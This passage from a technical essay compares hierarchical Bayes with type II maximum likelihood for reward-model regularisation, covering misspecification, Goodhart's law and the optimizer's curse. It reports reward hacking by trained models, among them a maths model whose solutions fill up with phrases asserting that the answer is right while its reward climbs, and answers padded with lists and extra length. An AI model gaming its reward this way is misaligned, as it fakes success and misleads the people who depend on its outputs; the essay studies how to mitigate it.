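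If k weights share one α, the calculation gives (b + ‖w‖²/2)^−(a+k/2), which is the prior behind the averaged training penalty in the previous section. The problem with that penalty came from using the peak of the resulting posterior, which is misleading. Hierarchical Bayes avoids this by averaging over the whole posterior.

The Student-t also describes predictions in directions that no comparison covers. In those directions μ(α) is zero for every α, so the means have no variance and MacKay's correction adds nothing, but the average of 1/α still exceeds 1/α̂. If p(α | D) is roughly a Gamma distribution with shape γ/2, which matches the variance of 2/γ for log α, the prediction is a Student-t with γ degrees of freedom. Its standard deviation is √(γ/(γ − 2)) times the plug-in value, or 1.7 times at γ = 3 and 1.02 times at γ = 50. The chance of a value more than three plug-in standard deviations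 from zero is 5.8% at γ = 3 and 0.4% at γ = 50, compared with 0.3% under the plug-in.

### Choosing a hyper-prior

Several hyper-priors are in common use, and each implies a different prior for a single weight.

| Hyper-prior | Implied prior for one weight | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| α fixed | Gaussian | Thin tails |
| Gamma on α | Student-t | Rounded peak, power-law tails |
| Log-normal on α | No closed form | Tails between those of a Gaussian and a Student-t |
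| Half-Cauchy on the standard deviation 1/√α | Horseshoe | Infinite peak at zero, tails like a Cauchy distribution |
| Flat in log α | Proportional to 1/\|w\| | Total probability is infinite |

Polson and colleagues favour the horseshoe, which is minimax optimal (no other estimator has a better worst-case error rate) for estimating a long list of means when most are zero. A reward model with many irrelevant features might resemble that problem.

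With preference data, the flat hyper-prior gives α a posterior that can't be normalised. As α grows, the model's predictions approach even odds for every comparison, so the evidence from M comparisons levels off at 2^−M rather than falling to zero. The hyper-prior puts infinite mass on these large values, so the posterior's total is infinite. The same thing happens at small α if some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, which is likely when there are more features than comparisons. A proper hyper-prior makes the total finite, but its limits still affect the result when the comparisons carry little information about α.

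Averaging depends most on the hyper-prior when γ is small, which is also when it differs most from the plug-in. For a rough calculation, suppose log α has a Gaussian hyper-prior with standard deviation 2, which contributes a precision of 1/4, while the data contribute about γ/2. The hyper-prior then has 14% of the weight at γ = 3 and 1% at γ = 50. Moving its centre by a factor of ten changes the estimate of α by a factor of 1.4 at γ = 3 and 1.02 at γ = 50.

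### Averaging over a grid of regularisation strengths

A developer can approximate the integral with a few values α₁, …, α_J. Each fitted model gets a weight

ω_j = p(D | α_j) · π_j / Σᵢ p(D | αᵢ) · πᵢ,

where π_j is the hyper-prior probability of α_j. The averaged prediction for a new pair is Σⱼ ω_j · P(x₁ ≻ x₂ | D, α_j). If three equally likely settings have log evidence of −100, −101 and −105, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

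Simpson, Lalchand and Rasmussen (2020), in *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling*, choose the grid automatically. Nested sampling starts with a set of draws from the hyper-prior, 100 in most of their experiments. It repeatedly removes the draw with the lowest evidence and replaces it with one that has higher evidence. Each removed value keeps a weight equal to its evidence times the share of the hyper-prior it represents. The result is a finite weighted set of hyperparameter values, concentrated where the evidence is high.

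An unweighted ensemble would count the three models in the example above equally, as if the comparisons carried no information about α. Ensemble members usually share one regularisation strength and differ only in their random seed or training order, so their disagreement reflects variation in training at that setting and leaves out uncertainty about the setting. A weighted grid can also understate the uncertainty if each model supplies only its most probable weights, because the spread of their predictions captures only the variance of the means. In the thinly covered direction above, that is 4.18 out of a total variance of 9.18.

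### Evidence from Gaussian processes

The best direct comparisons come from Gaussian processes, which place a prior on functions instead of weights. Any finite set of function values has a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. The linear reward model is a special case with kernel φ(x)·φ(x′)/α. Most kernels also have a length-scale, which sets how quickly the function varies. If the hyperparameters are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the integral over functions can be computed exactly, so experimenters can change how they treat the hyperparameters without changing the rest of the model.

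*Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Filippone and Girolami, 2013) is the study closest to preference learning, because it used binary labels and a likelihood similar to Bradley–Terry. Filippone and Girolami took five standard classification data sets and drew 40 training sets at each of several sizes. Each classifier could abstain on the test cases where its predictions were least certain. They plotted accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of abstentions and scored each classifier by the area under that curve. They then repeated this with a measure of ranking quality in place of accuracy.

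Two of Filippone and Girolami's classifiers used the same Gaussian approximation for the function values, but one maximised the evidence over the hyperparameters while the other averaged over them. Averaging generally gave better scores, and they found it especially valuable for small data sets. A third classifier also replaced the approximation with exact sampling and generally did best. Its advantage over the second came mostly from how it integrated over the function values, so it is not evidence about how to treat the hyperparameters.

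For regression, Lalchand and Rasmussen's *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) compared type II maximum likelihood with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to sample from the hyperparameter posterior. Two of the four data sets were time series, where the models had to predict later values from earlier ones. The other two were split randomly in half for training and testing. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the negative log predictive density (NLPD), which also penalises misplaced confidence. Lower is better for both.

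| Data set (number of hyperparameters) | RMSE, type II | RMSE, averaged | NLPD, type II | NLPD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ series (11) | 4.23 | 2.37 | 3.03 | 2.53 |
| Airline series (6) | 21.08 | 16.47 | 4.62 | 4.31 |
| Concrete (10) | 6.12 | 5.47 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| Wine (13) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Averaging helped most on the two time series. On the CO₂ series, the type II intervals were too narrow, while the averaged intervals contained the later observations. The improvement in RMSE is far larger than its standard error on CO₂, but only slightly larger on Airline and Concrete.

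A good predictive score does not, however, prove that the average is accurate. On the CO₂ series, a cruder average that replaced the hyperparameter posterior with a Gaussian scored an NLPD of about 2.0, better than the more exact HMC. On the Airline series, the 100 training points determined several hyperparameters so poorly that Lalchand and Rasmussen had to use tighter hyper-priors, centred on the type II estimates that averaging was meant to replace.

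Simpson and colleagues report that, on a series of daily births, the nominal 95% intervals contained 84% of the test points under type II maximum likelihood, 93% under HMC and 99% under nested sampling. Type II was clearly overconfident, and nested sampling was somewhat too cautious. On a second series, of radio data, the three methods performed similarly.

They also compared predictions on 13 time series, using a flexible kernel with 22 hyperparameters. The mean NLPD was 18.7 for type II, 6.3 for HMC and 6.0 for nested sampling. One series on wages, where type II scored 159, accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the means are 7.0, 6.1 and 5.9. Nested sampling beats type II on 11 of the 13 series. With a simpler kernel, and again without the wages series, the means are 7.5 for type II, 6.5 for HMC and 7.6 for nested sampling. The two averaging methods differ from each other as much as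 HMC differs from type II, so implementation details matter too.

Type II failed most severely on a two-dimensional pattern, where the kernel had about as many hyperparameters as there were training points (50). It scored an NLPD of 216, while both averaging methods scored about 2.6. Part of such a gap may come from a poor search, because flexible kernels give the evidence many peaks and an optimiser can stop at one that isn't the highest. On the 13 time series, Simpson and colleagues started each type II search from the best of 1,000 trial settings, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

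The advantage nearly disappears with a simpler kernel and more data. In *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022) tested an approximation that summarises the training data with 100 points, using five regression data sets of 308 to 1,599 observations and ten random splits of each. Averaging reduced the RMSE on every data set, but only by 0.2% to 6%, and no reduction exceeded one standard error. Averaging took 1.2 to 2 times as long as type II. In a synthetic example with a gap in the data, type II fitted too short a length-scale and too little noise, and the methods differed mainly away from the training points.

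More data do not always determine the hyperparameters. Lalchand and colleagues point out that, for some kernels, no number of observations from a fixed region can separately determine the length-scale and the size of the variations. The evidence then has a long ridge of nearly equal height, and a point estimate picks one place on it almost arbitrarily. Lalchand and colleagues accept, however, that averaging might be counter-productive in simple conditions.

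### False certainty at the boundary

The plug-in estimate can also go wrong by taking an extreme value. *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem* (Scott and Berger, 2010) studies regressions in which each of m possible predictors belongs to the model with unknown probability p. For a reward model, the predictors might be features that raters may or may not care about. Type II maximum likelihood estimates p by maximising the evidence.

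Suppose there is one feature, and the data are slightly more probable without it, with marginal likelihoods in the ratio 1 to 0.9. If p is the prior probability that the feature is relevant, the evidence for p is proportional to (1 − p) + 0.9p, which is highest at p = 0. Type II maximum likelihood therefore sets p to 0, which makes the probability that the feature is irrelevant 100%. Averaging over a uniform hyper-prior on p gives 1/1.9, or about 53%.

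The argument holds for any number of features. The evidence for p is a weighted average of the marginal likelihoods of all the models, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. If the empty model has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a little, the evidence is highest at p = 0, which puts all the weight on that model. Likewise, if the full model has the highest marginal likelihood, the evidence is highest at p = 1.

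Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 data sets with 14 predictors and 60 observations each, drawing p uniformly. The type II estimate of p was 0 or 1 in almost 15% of them, and in 16% when there were only 16 observations. Under this design, the true model contains none or all of the predictors in 2 out of 15 data sets, or 13%, so the rate is less alarming than it looks. The problem is that an estimate of 0 or 1 rules out every other model, even when the data barely favour the chosen one. Scott and Berger also drew p from distributions that did not match the uniform hyper-prior. Hierarchical Bayes still pulled its estimates only moderately towards 0.5, whereas the type II estimate was 0 or 1 nearly half the time when p was mostly close to those values.

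Type II did better on another measure, the average distance between a method's inclusion probabilities and those of someone who knew p. With p fixed at 0.1, Scott and Berger found an average distance of 0.36 for type II and 0.40 for hierarchical Bayes. Hierarchical Bayes had the lower median distance, at 0.27 against 0.30, but its large errors were larger than type II's.

Weight decay has the same weakness if each weight has its own α. Suppose the data estimate a weight as x, with noise of standard deviation 1. The evidence for a prior variance τ is N(x | 0, 1 + τ), which peaks at τ = x² − 1 if |x| exceeds 1 and at zero otherwise. If the true weight is 1, x falls between −1 and 1 in 48% of samples, and type II maximum likelihood then sets the weight to exactly zero, with no error bar. A later section covers similar boundary estimates for small groups of judges.

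Scott and Berger also give an example that helps explain the disagreement between Wolpert and MacKay. They took m unknown means from a Gaussian with unknown centre and observed each mean once with noise. As m grows, the two treatments agree more closely about any single mean, but the KL divergence between their posteriors for the whole list tends to (1 − log 2)/2, or about 0.15, rather than zero. The plug-in treatment leaves out the small error in the estimated centre, which is negligible for any one mean but adds up across the list because all the means share it.

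### When both treatments fail

Averaging cannot correct an unsuitable family of priors. Rousseau and Szabo showed that the two treatments share a convergence rate for a wide range of hyper-priors, including inverse-gamma and Weibull distributions on the scale of the prior, but a shared rate does not imply that the two posteriors become identical. Both treatments also learn more slowly than the best possible method if the prior describes functions much rougher than the true one and only its overall scale is adjustable. With a prior of smoothness ½ and a true function of smoothness 2, the error falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−2/5).

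Both treatments can also be overconfident. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Honest Bayesian confidence sets for the L²-norm*, studied a long sequence of coefficients observed with noise, under a prior whose single hyperparameter sets how quickly the coefficients shrink along the sequence. They constructed a true sequence with long runs of zeros, each followed by a block of small coefficients. At certain sample sizes, each coefficient in the next block is too small to stand out from the noise, so the data favour a prior that shrinks the block almost to zero. Because the block is long, the small errors add up to a large total error.

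At those sample sizes, the probability that the type II credible set contains the truth tends to zero, even if the researcher enlarges the set by any constant factor. Whatever the hyper-prior, there is some truth for which the hierarchical Bayes credible sets either miss in the same way or are far larger than necessary. Averaging does not help because the posterior for the hyperparameter concentrates around the same bad value.

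Szabó and colleagues restore reliable coverage by choosing the hyperparameter to balance an estimate of the squared error from shrinkage against the posterior variance, instead of maximising the evidence. The failure occurs only for unusual true sequences, and the type II sets are reliable for sequences that satisfy a condition excluding such long quiet stretches. A reward model could still face a version of the problem if raters care strongly about features that hardly vary in the training comparisons, because averaging over α would confidently apply a prior learned from other features to these ones.

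### Paying for the full average

Whether the full average is worth the extra computation depends on how large an error the type II approximation makes. Polson and colleagues follow I. J. Good in arguing that the approximation works well with many groups that each carry some information, and badly with few groups that vary a lot internally. They cite earlier calculations showing that plug-in intervals contain the true value too rarely, and that the shortfall depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameter. Statisticians have proposed bootstrap corrections, which Polson and colleagues see as restoring the uncertainty that the plug-in left out.

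Polson and colleagues also argue that the full calculation takes almost no effort with modern computation, which leaves little reason for the shortcut. The Gaussian-process timings support this for small models, where averaging at most doubled the running time. A large reward model is different because a developer may have to refit it for every value of α.

Rizzelli and colleagues are more favourable to the plug-in, which they see as a way to compute an approximate posterior. They point out that a hyper-prior has its own settings, which researchers must choose and often estimate from the data as well. Hierarchical Bayes therefore moves the choice up a level without removing it. This can still help when each weight has its own variance, in which case type II can collapse to the boundary. The Bayesian lasso gives those variances a shared hyper-prior, integrates over them, and uses type II only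 for the one remaining setting. If at least one true weight is nonzero, the problem is then regular and the plug-in again approximates a genuine posterior.

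## The case that the main errors lie outside the model

Maximising the evidence and averaging over α both start from a given family of reward functions and differ only in how they spread belief across it. The third view is that this difference matters little, because an optimiser gains most from errors that no member of the family can represent. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model, the prior and the noise assumptions describes the true reward.

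### Demski's argument

The general form of the argument comes from Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, had proposed to avoid this problem by giving an AI system a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of one reward function. Demski had claimed that this works at least for regressional Goodhart, where a high score is partly luck, and wrote the essay to withdraw that claim.

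Bayesian updating does correct for luck by shrinking each noisy score towards the prior mean. If the prior is correct, the top output's true reward no longer falls short of its adjusted score on average, an identity discussed in the next section.

That promise depends on how good the prior is. Demski therefore also asks for calibration, which means that no rule for adjusting scores according to their size could improve them. Suppose outputs with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would start lowering such scores, but a Bayesian learner might never do so, however many cases it saw, if none of its hypotheses described the pattern. But calibration comes from experience, so it gives little protection against extreme outputs of a kind nobody has checked before.

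The missing condition is realisability, which means that one of the hypotheses is true. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it, and without it beliefs may keep oscillating as evidence arrives. Demski thinks the condition is unrealistic, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a system inside it could represent.

Broadening the distribution so that the true reward gets some weight does not guarantee an output that scores well under it, because the weight only sets the rate at which an optimiser trades one hypothesis against another. Suppose every candidate reward runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight 0.4. An output worth 0 under the true reward and 1 under all the others has an expected score of 0.6, which beats the 0.4 for an output worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the others. In the worst case, the true reward may not affect the optimiser's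 choice unless it has more than half the weight. Demski grants that real cases should be milder, because hypotheses that fit the same evidence will tend to agree.

Demski's simplest point is that an average of imperfect rewards is another imperfect reward. For linear reward models this is literally true. If the settings α₁, …, α_J have posterior weights ω_j and mean weight vectors ŵ_j, the averaged score is

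Σⱼ ω_j φ(x)·ŵ_j = φ(x)·(Σⱼ ω_j ŵ_j),

which is a single linear reward function. A policy that maximises the expected score under hierarchical Bayes has one fixed target, just as it would under the plug-in. Demski accepts that the averaged target may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but expects it to break down about as badly under enough pressure. An alternative is to limit the pressure. Quantilisation, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the top one.

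### Armstrong's replies

In the comments on the essay, Armstrong agreed that the approach needs realisability but thought designers could secure it by construction. If they define the desired reward as the result of a specified process for working out human preferences, that reward belongs to the set of hypotheses by definition, provided the set is large enough. They don't have to foresee every future problem, since they only need to define preferences under which something will count as a problem when it arises.

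Armstrong also disputed the threshold of one half, which holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward falls steeply whenever some essential ingredient runs short, depriving it of that ingredient greatly lowers the expected score, even if its weight is modest. Demski answered that people don't exactly have a utility function, so it is more robust to plan for a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. He agreed that some further assumption is necessary, but preferred to look for one in how much the candidate rewards agree.

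Armstrong has also argued that some apparent failures are not failures. A robot on a row of three squares might face a 50.1% chance that only the left end pays a reward and a 49.9% chance that only the right end does. Its best policy is to go left and stay there. Someone who cared only about the right end would have accepted the rule behind that policy before learning the probabilities. If returns diminish even slightly, the best policy instead keeps visiting both ends. The less likely reward does worse, ending up below zero, if the robot has an option that pays 1.5 under the more likely reward and −0.1 under the other, because the robot takes it.

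Another of Armstrong's conditions applies directly to weight decay, because a large α penalises complexity, and such a penalty can give the true reward too little probability. Averaging over α helps a little, since it includes smaller values of α. But Armstrong concedes that trouble is likely if the true reward is not among the candidates, and calls this probably the most important problem in the area. The two largely agree on this, but disagree about whether a designer can build a large enough family of candidates.

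### A feature that raters never penalised

Answer length shows how a family can leave out the truth. Let ℓ be the length of an answer, in units where raters saw nothing longer than 1. Suppose the true reward is ℓ − ℓ²/4, so that extra length helps up to ℓ = 2 and hurts after that. In everything the raters saw, longer was better, with an average slope of 0.75. A reward model with a single linear weight on length has the posterior mean

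μ(α) = 0.75 · λ/(λ + α),

which is positive for every α, and so is any average over α. With λ = 100, the model scores an answer of length 6 as follows.

| α | Weight on length | Predicted score | Posterior s.d. | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.60 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 0.60 | −3 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 0.42 | −3 |

At each setting, the true score is about 12 standard deviations below the prediction, and the chance that the weight is negative is below one in ten million. A hyper-prior that covers this ten-thousandfold range adds uncertainty about how steeply the score rises with length, but every reward function in the mixture is still a straight line.

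If the developer adds a second feature, ℓ² − ℓ, the score can curve with length. When the training lengths are evenly spread, the comparisons constrain the new feature's weight about fifteen times less than the first, so its λ is about 7. At α = 1, the standard deviation for the long answer rises from 0.6 to about 11, which is large enough to easily cover the true score. At α = 100, it is only 2.9. The treatment of α starts to matter once the model family contains a suitable function, but no treatment of α could have added the feature.

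*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. It splits a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour. An optimised policy weights outputs by the exponential of their reward, so the spurious part multiplies each output's probability by an extra factor. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

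### Errors that all the models share

A neural reward model learns its own features, so its family is much larger than a set of straight lines. It therefore matters whether separately trained networks disagree where they are wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential test of this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when the researchers optimised outputs against one of them, the others scored those outputs lower, especially the ones with a different pretraining seed.

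Averaging five reward models improved best-of-n results on summaries of Reddit posts. With a larger T5 model as judge, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the unoptimised policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3% of the time, and one with different pretraining seeds won 90%.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the whole ensemble shared. The share of a chat assistant's answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the data but underestimate it far away, where all the members extrapolate in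 the same wrong direction.

The study varied seeds but not regularisation, so it is evidence about uncertainty over weights. Reward models that differed only in α would also share their pretraining, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree more.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why agreement proves so little. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

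σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². Adding any function h of the output (centred so that it averages zero) to the true reward and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores can separate the shared error from the true reward. The same algebra applies to reward models fitted at different values of α. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering rewards where an ensemble disagrees. It has to assume that the measured uncertainty bounds the size of the misspecification, which fails when the models share errors.

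Information from outside the ensemble can help, and a small amount may help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics, using as its reward the probability that a learned judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the solutions filled up with phrases asserting that the answer was right. Averaging four different judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, whereas showing the judge the true answer in only 1% of prompts largely did.

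Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training a policy more cautiously can increase the damage from later optimising it against reward models. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference data at three strengths of the penalty for leaving the reference policy: 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and tracked its accuracy on the same kind of mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the stretches where the proxy had gained more than true accuracy, relative to their starting values. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most cautious policy did worst. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

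This is weak evidence. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy and true gains was negative for most of training, meaning true accuracy had gained more by the paper's definition, and the damage measure excludes those stretches. The penalty in the second phase also grew with the first-phase setting, so the experiment changed two things at once. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the cautious policy's outputs, but the measured entropies were nearly identical (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix implies that a stronger penalty raises entropy. Their pessimism also concerns distance from a reference policy, not uncertainty about rewards, so the result is only weakly relevant to either treatment of α.

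### The tail of the error

The harm from an unmodelled error depends on how often the error is extreme. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as S = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of G, and look at the outputs with the highest S.

If the goal G and the error ξ are both normal, G keeps rising with stricter selection, although the correlation between S and G among the top outputs slowly falls to zero. If the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, the expected goal levels off, and further selection neither raises nor lowers it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the error has a power-law tail, and the expected goal rises at first but later falls back to the level it had with no selection.

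S can be very high only if the output is very good or the error is very large. If errors follow a power law, a single huge error is by far the more likely explanation, and an error independent of the goal carries no information about it. Even a high overall correlation between the proxy and the goal gives only limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99 becomes risky when the developer keeps less than the top 14% of outputs. To keep only the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, the developer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

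Independent errors can waste the whole effort, but they cannot push the expected goal below its starting level. Dependent errors can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more generally. For jointly normal variables, where a and b are the variances of goal and error and c is their covariance, selecting S above a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

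m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This rises with m whenever a exceeds b, the case they analyse. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so even thin-tailed errors do harm if they are large and tend to be highest where the goal is lowest. Length has a similar effect, because the error grows as the answer gets worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed examples, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

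Limiting the KL divergence doesn't remove the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true reward, and barely diverge from the reference policy because they need to produce extreme outputs only occasionally. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random and generated texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring about those two models. But a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

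The treatment of α has little effect on this tail. If a reward model overrates a feature by δ per unit, the error exceeds t whenever the feature exceeds t/δ. When the feature follows a power law, a different α changes δ and rescales the errors, but the exponent stays the same. Averaging over α also produces Student-t tails, but these describe uncertainty about one score, not the spread of actual errors across outputs.

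### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

Bayesian averaging can fail even if the model family contains a good solution. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian neural networks, sampled with high-accuracy HMC, with networks that used only the most probable weights. For one network, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images from a standard data set. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, while the most probable weights were 69% accurate.

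In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect the fit, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, but Bayesian averaging draws them at random from the prior. If noise then lights up the corners of a test image, the weights pass it on to the rest of the network. The same happens for any combination of inputs that stays constant throughout training. Models that are linear in their weights largely avoid this problem, because their average prediction equals the prediction from the most probable weights. A Bayesian final layer on fixed features would therefore keep sensible mean scores, but a reward model that is Bayesian in all its layers might not.

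Izmailov and colleagues kept the prior fixed within each comparison, so they tested Bayesian treatment of the weights, not of the hyperparameters. For the first layer, they then replaced the usual Gaussian prior, which has the same variance in every direction, with one whose variance in each direction follows the variance of the training inputs. This keeps weights near zero in directions where the inputs never vary. Accuracy improved on most of the corrupted images, though on some, Bayesian averaging was still less accurate than using the most probable weights. The improvement came from changing the prior's structure, which no treatment of a single shared α can do.

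### What a partial correction is worth

The best reply to this case is that a partial correction can still be worth having. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the reference policy's outputs, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models reduces over-optimisation. However, averaging more training runs only brings the proxy closer to the mean of all such runs, which keeps any error they share.

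Afrin and Shihab allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a developer picks the best of K outputs by average score, and the error of that average has thin tails and variance v. The expected loss compared with picking the truly best output is at most

2√(2v · log K).

In the example with ρ = 0.5, moving from one judge to five cuts v by 40%, so the bound for five judges and 1,024 candidates is the same as for one judge and 64 candidates. This is useful for a developer with a fixed selection budget, but the bound describes the worst case, and actual losses could improve by more or less.

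A Bayesian treatment can address the errors on which plausible models disagree: those from label noise, chance variation between training runs, and uncertain weights on features the model already has. Treating α well helps with these errors because α affects how much uncertainty is assigned to directions with few comparisons. It cannot correct a missing feature or a bias that all the raters share. In the length example, the remedy is more varied data. If the training comparisons had included answers up to length 6, even the straight-line model would have learned a slope of about −0.5.

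## Does averaging over hyperparameters correct for selection?

Every Bayesian treatment shrinks the scores to allow for luck, including the plug-in method, which uses a single α. Averaging over α therefore helps only if it improves on the plug-in's correction.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the alternative with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three alternatives are all worth 0, and each has an unbiased estimate with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative is worth, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. The expected shortfall rises to 1.5 with 10 alternatives, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

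The curse weakens when the alternatives really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give these figures for three alternatives whose true values are equally spaced:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
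| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 for gaps of 1 and 2, because of an error in the simulation.

The optimizer's curse is regressional Goodhart in decision analysis, and Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that their paper and a similar one published a year later both used hierarchical models.

### Why exact posterior means do not disappoint

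Let Rᵢ be the true reward of output i, D the data, and mᵢ = E[Rᵢ | D] the posterior mean. A selection rule chooses output I with probabilities π(i | D). It may use the data and random numbers, but no other information about the rewards. Then

E[R_I | D] = Σᵢ π(i | D) · E[Rᵢ | D] = Σᵢ π(i | D) · mᵢ = E[m_I | D].

Averaging over data sets gives E[R_I] = E[m_I], so the expected disappointment is zero. Selection adds no bias because the posterior mean is already conditioned on all the information available to the selection rule. The proof holds for best-of-n at any n and for a policy with any KL budget. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also maximises expected reward among rules based on the same data.

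The expectation is over rewards drawn from the prior and data generated from those rewards, so the prior must correctly describe how true rewards vary. For one fixed set of rewards, the winner's true value can still fall below its posterior mean. If the three worthless alternatives above had a prior variance of 1, the posterior means would be half the estimates, and the winner would still fall short by 0.42 on average. Over many problems whose true values follow the prior, cases where the winner exceeds its posterior mean cancel these shortfalls.

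Aouad and colleagues use this identity in the appendix that proves their scaling law. Any policy allowed under a smaller KL budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the highest achievable expected proxy reward never falls as the budget grows. If the proxy is the exact posterior mean, the optimised policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so it never falls either. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which gold reward fell at larger budgets, is therefore a strong sign that their fitted reward models were not posterior means under a correct prior. It is not proof, because every run used the same gold model, which amounts to a single draw from the prior.

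Hierarchical Bayes satisfies the identity if the hyper-prior is correct too. Its posterior mean is the average of mᵢ(α) over p(α | D). A plug-in score uses mᵢ(α̂) instead, so for a given data set the chosen output should fall short of its score by

m_I(α̂) − E[m_I(α) | D].

The gap is positive when the chosen output turns out worse than expected and negative when it turns out better. Its size depends on how much the output's predicted reward varies across the plausible values of α.

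### When α cannot change the choice

The simplest case has n outputs with separate rewards, all measured equally well. Let zᵢ be the raw score of output i, meaning the estimate from the data alone, and let ν be the variance of its noise. With prior mean zero and prior variance 1/α, the posterior mean is

mᵢ(α) = zᵢ / (1 + αν).

The divisor is the same for every output, so changing α rescales all the scores without changing their order. Best-of-n therefore picks the same output under a fixed α, type II maximum likelihood or hierarchical Bayes, as it would from the raw scores.

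The treatments can differ only in the reward they predict. Suppose the noise variance and the true prior variance are both 1, so the correct score is half the raw score. The best of 100 outputs has an average raw score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. A developer who wrongly sets the prior variance to 9 keeps 90% of the raw score and predicts an average reward of 3.2, which is 1.4 too high. With 1,000 outputs the error grows to 1.8, so the same mistake in α causes a larger error as selection gets stronger.

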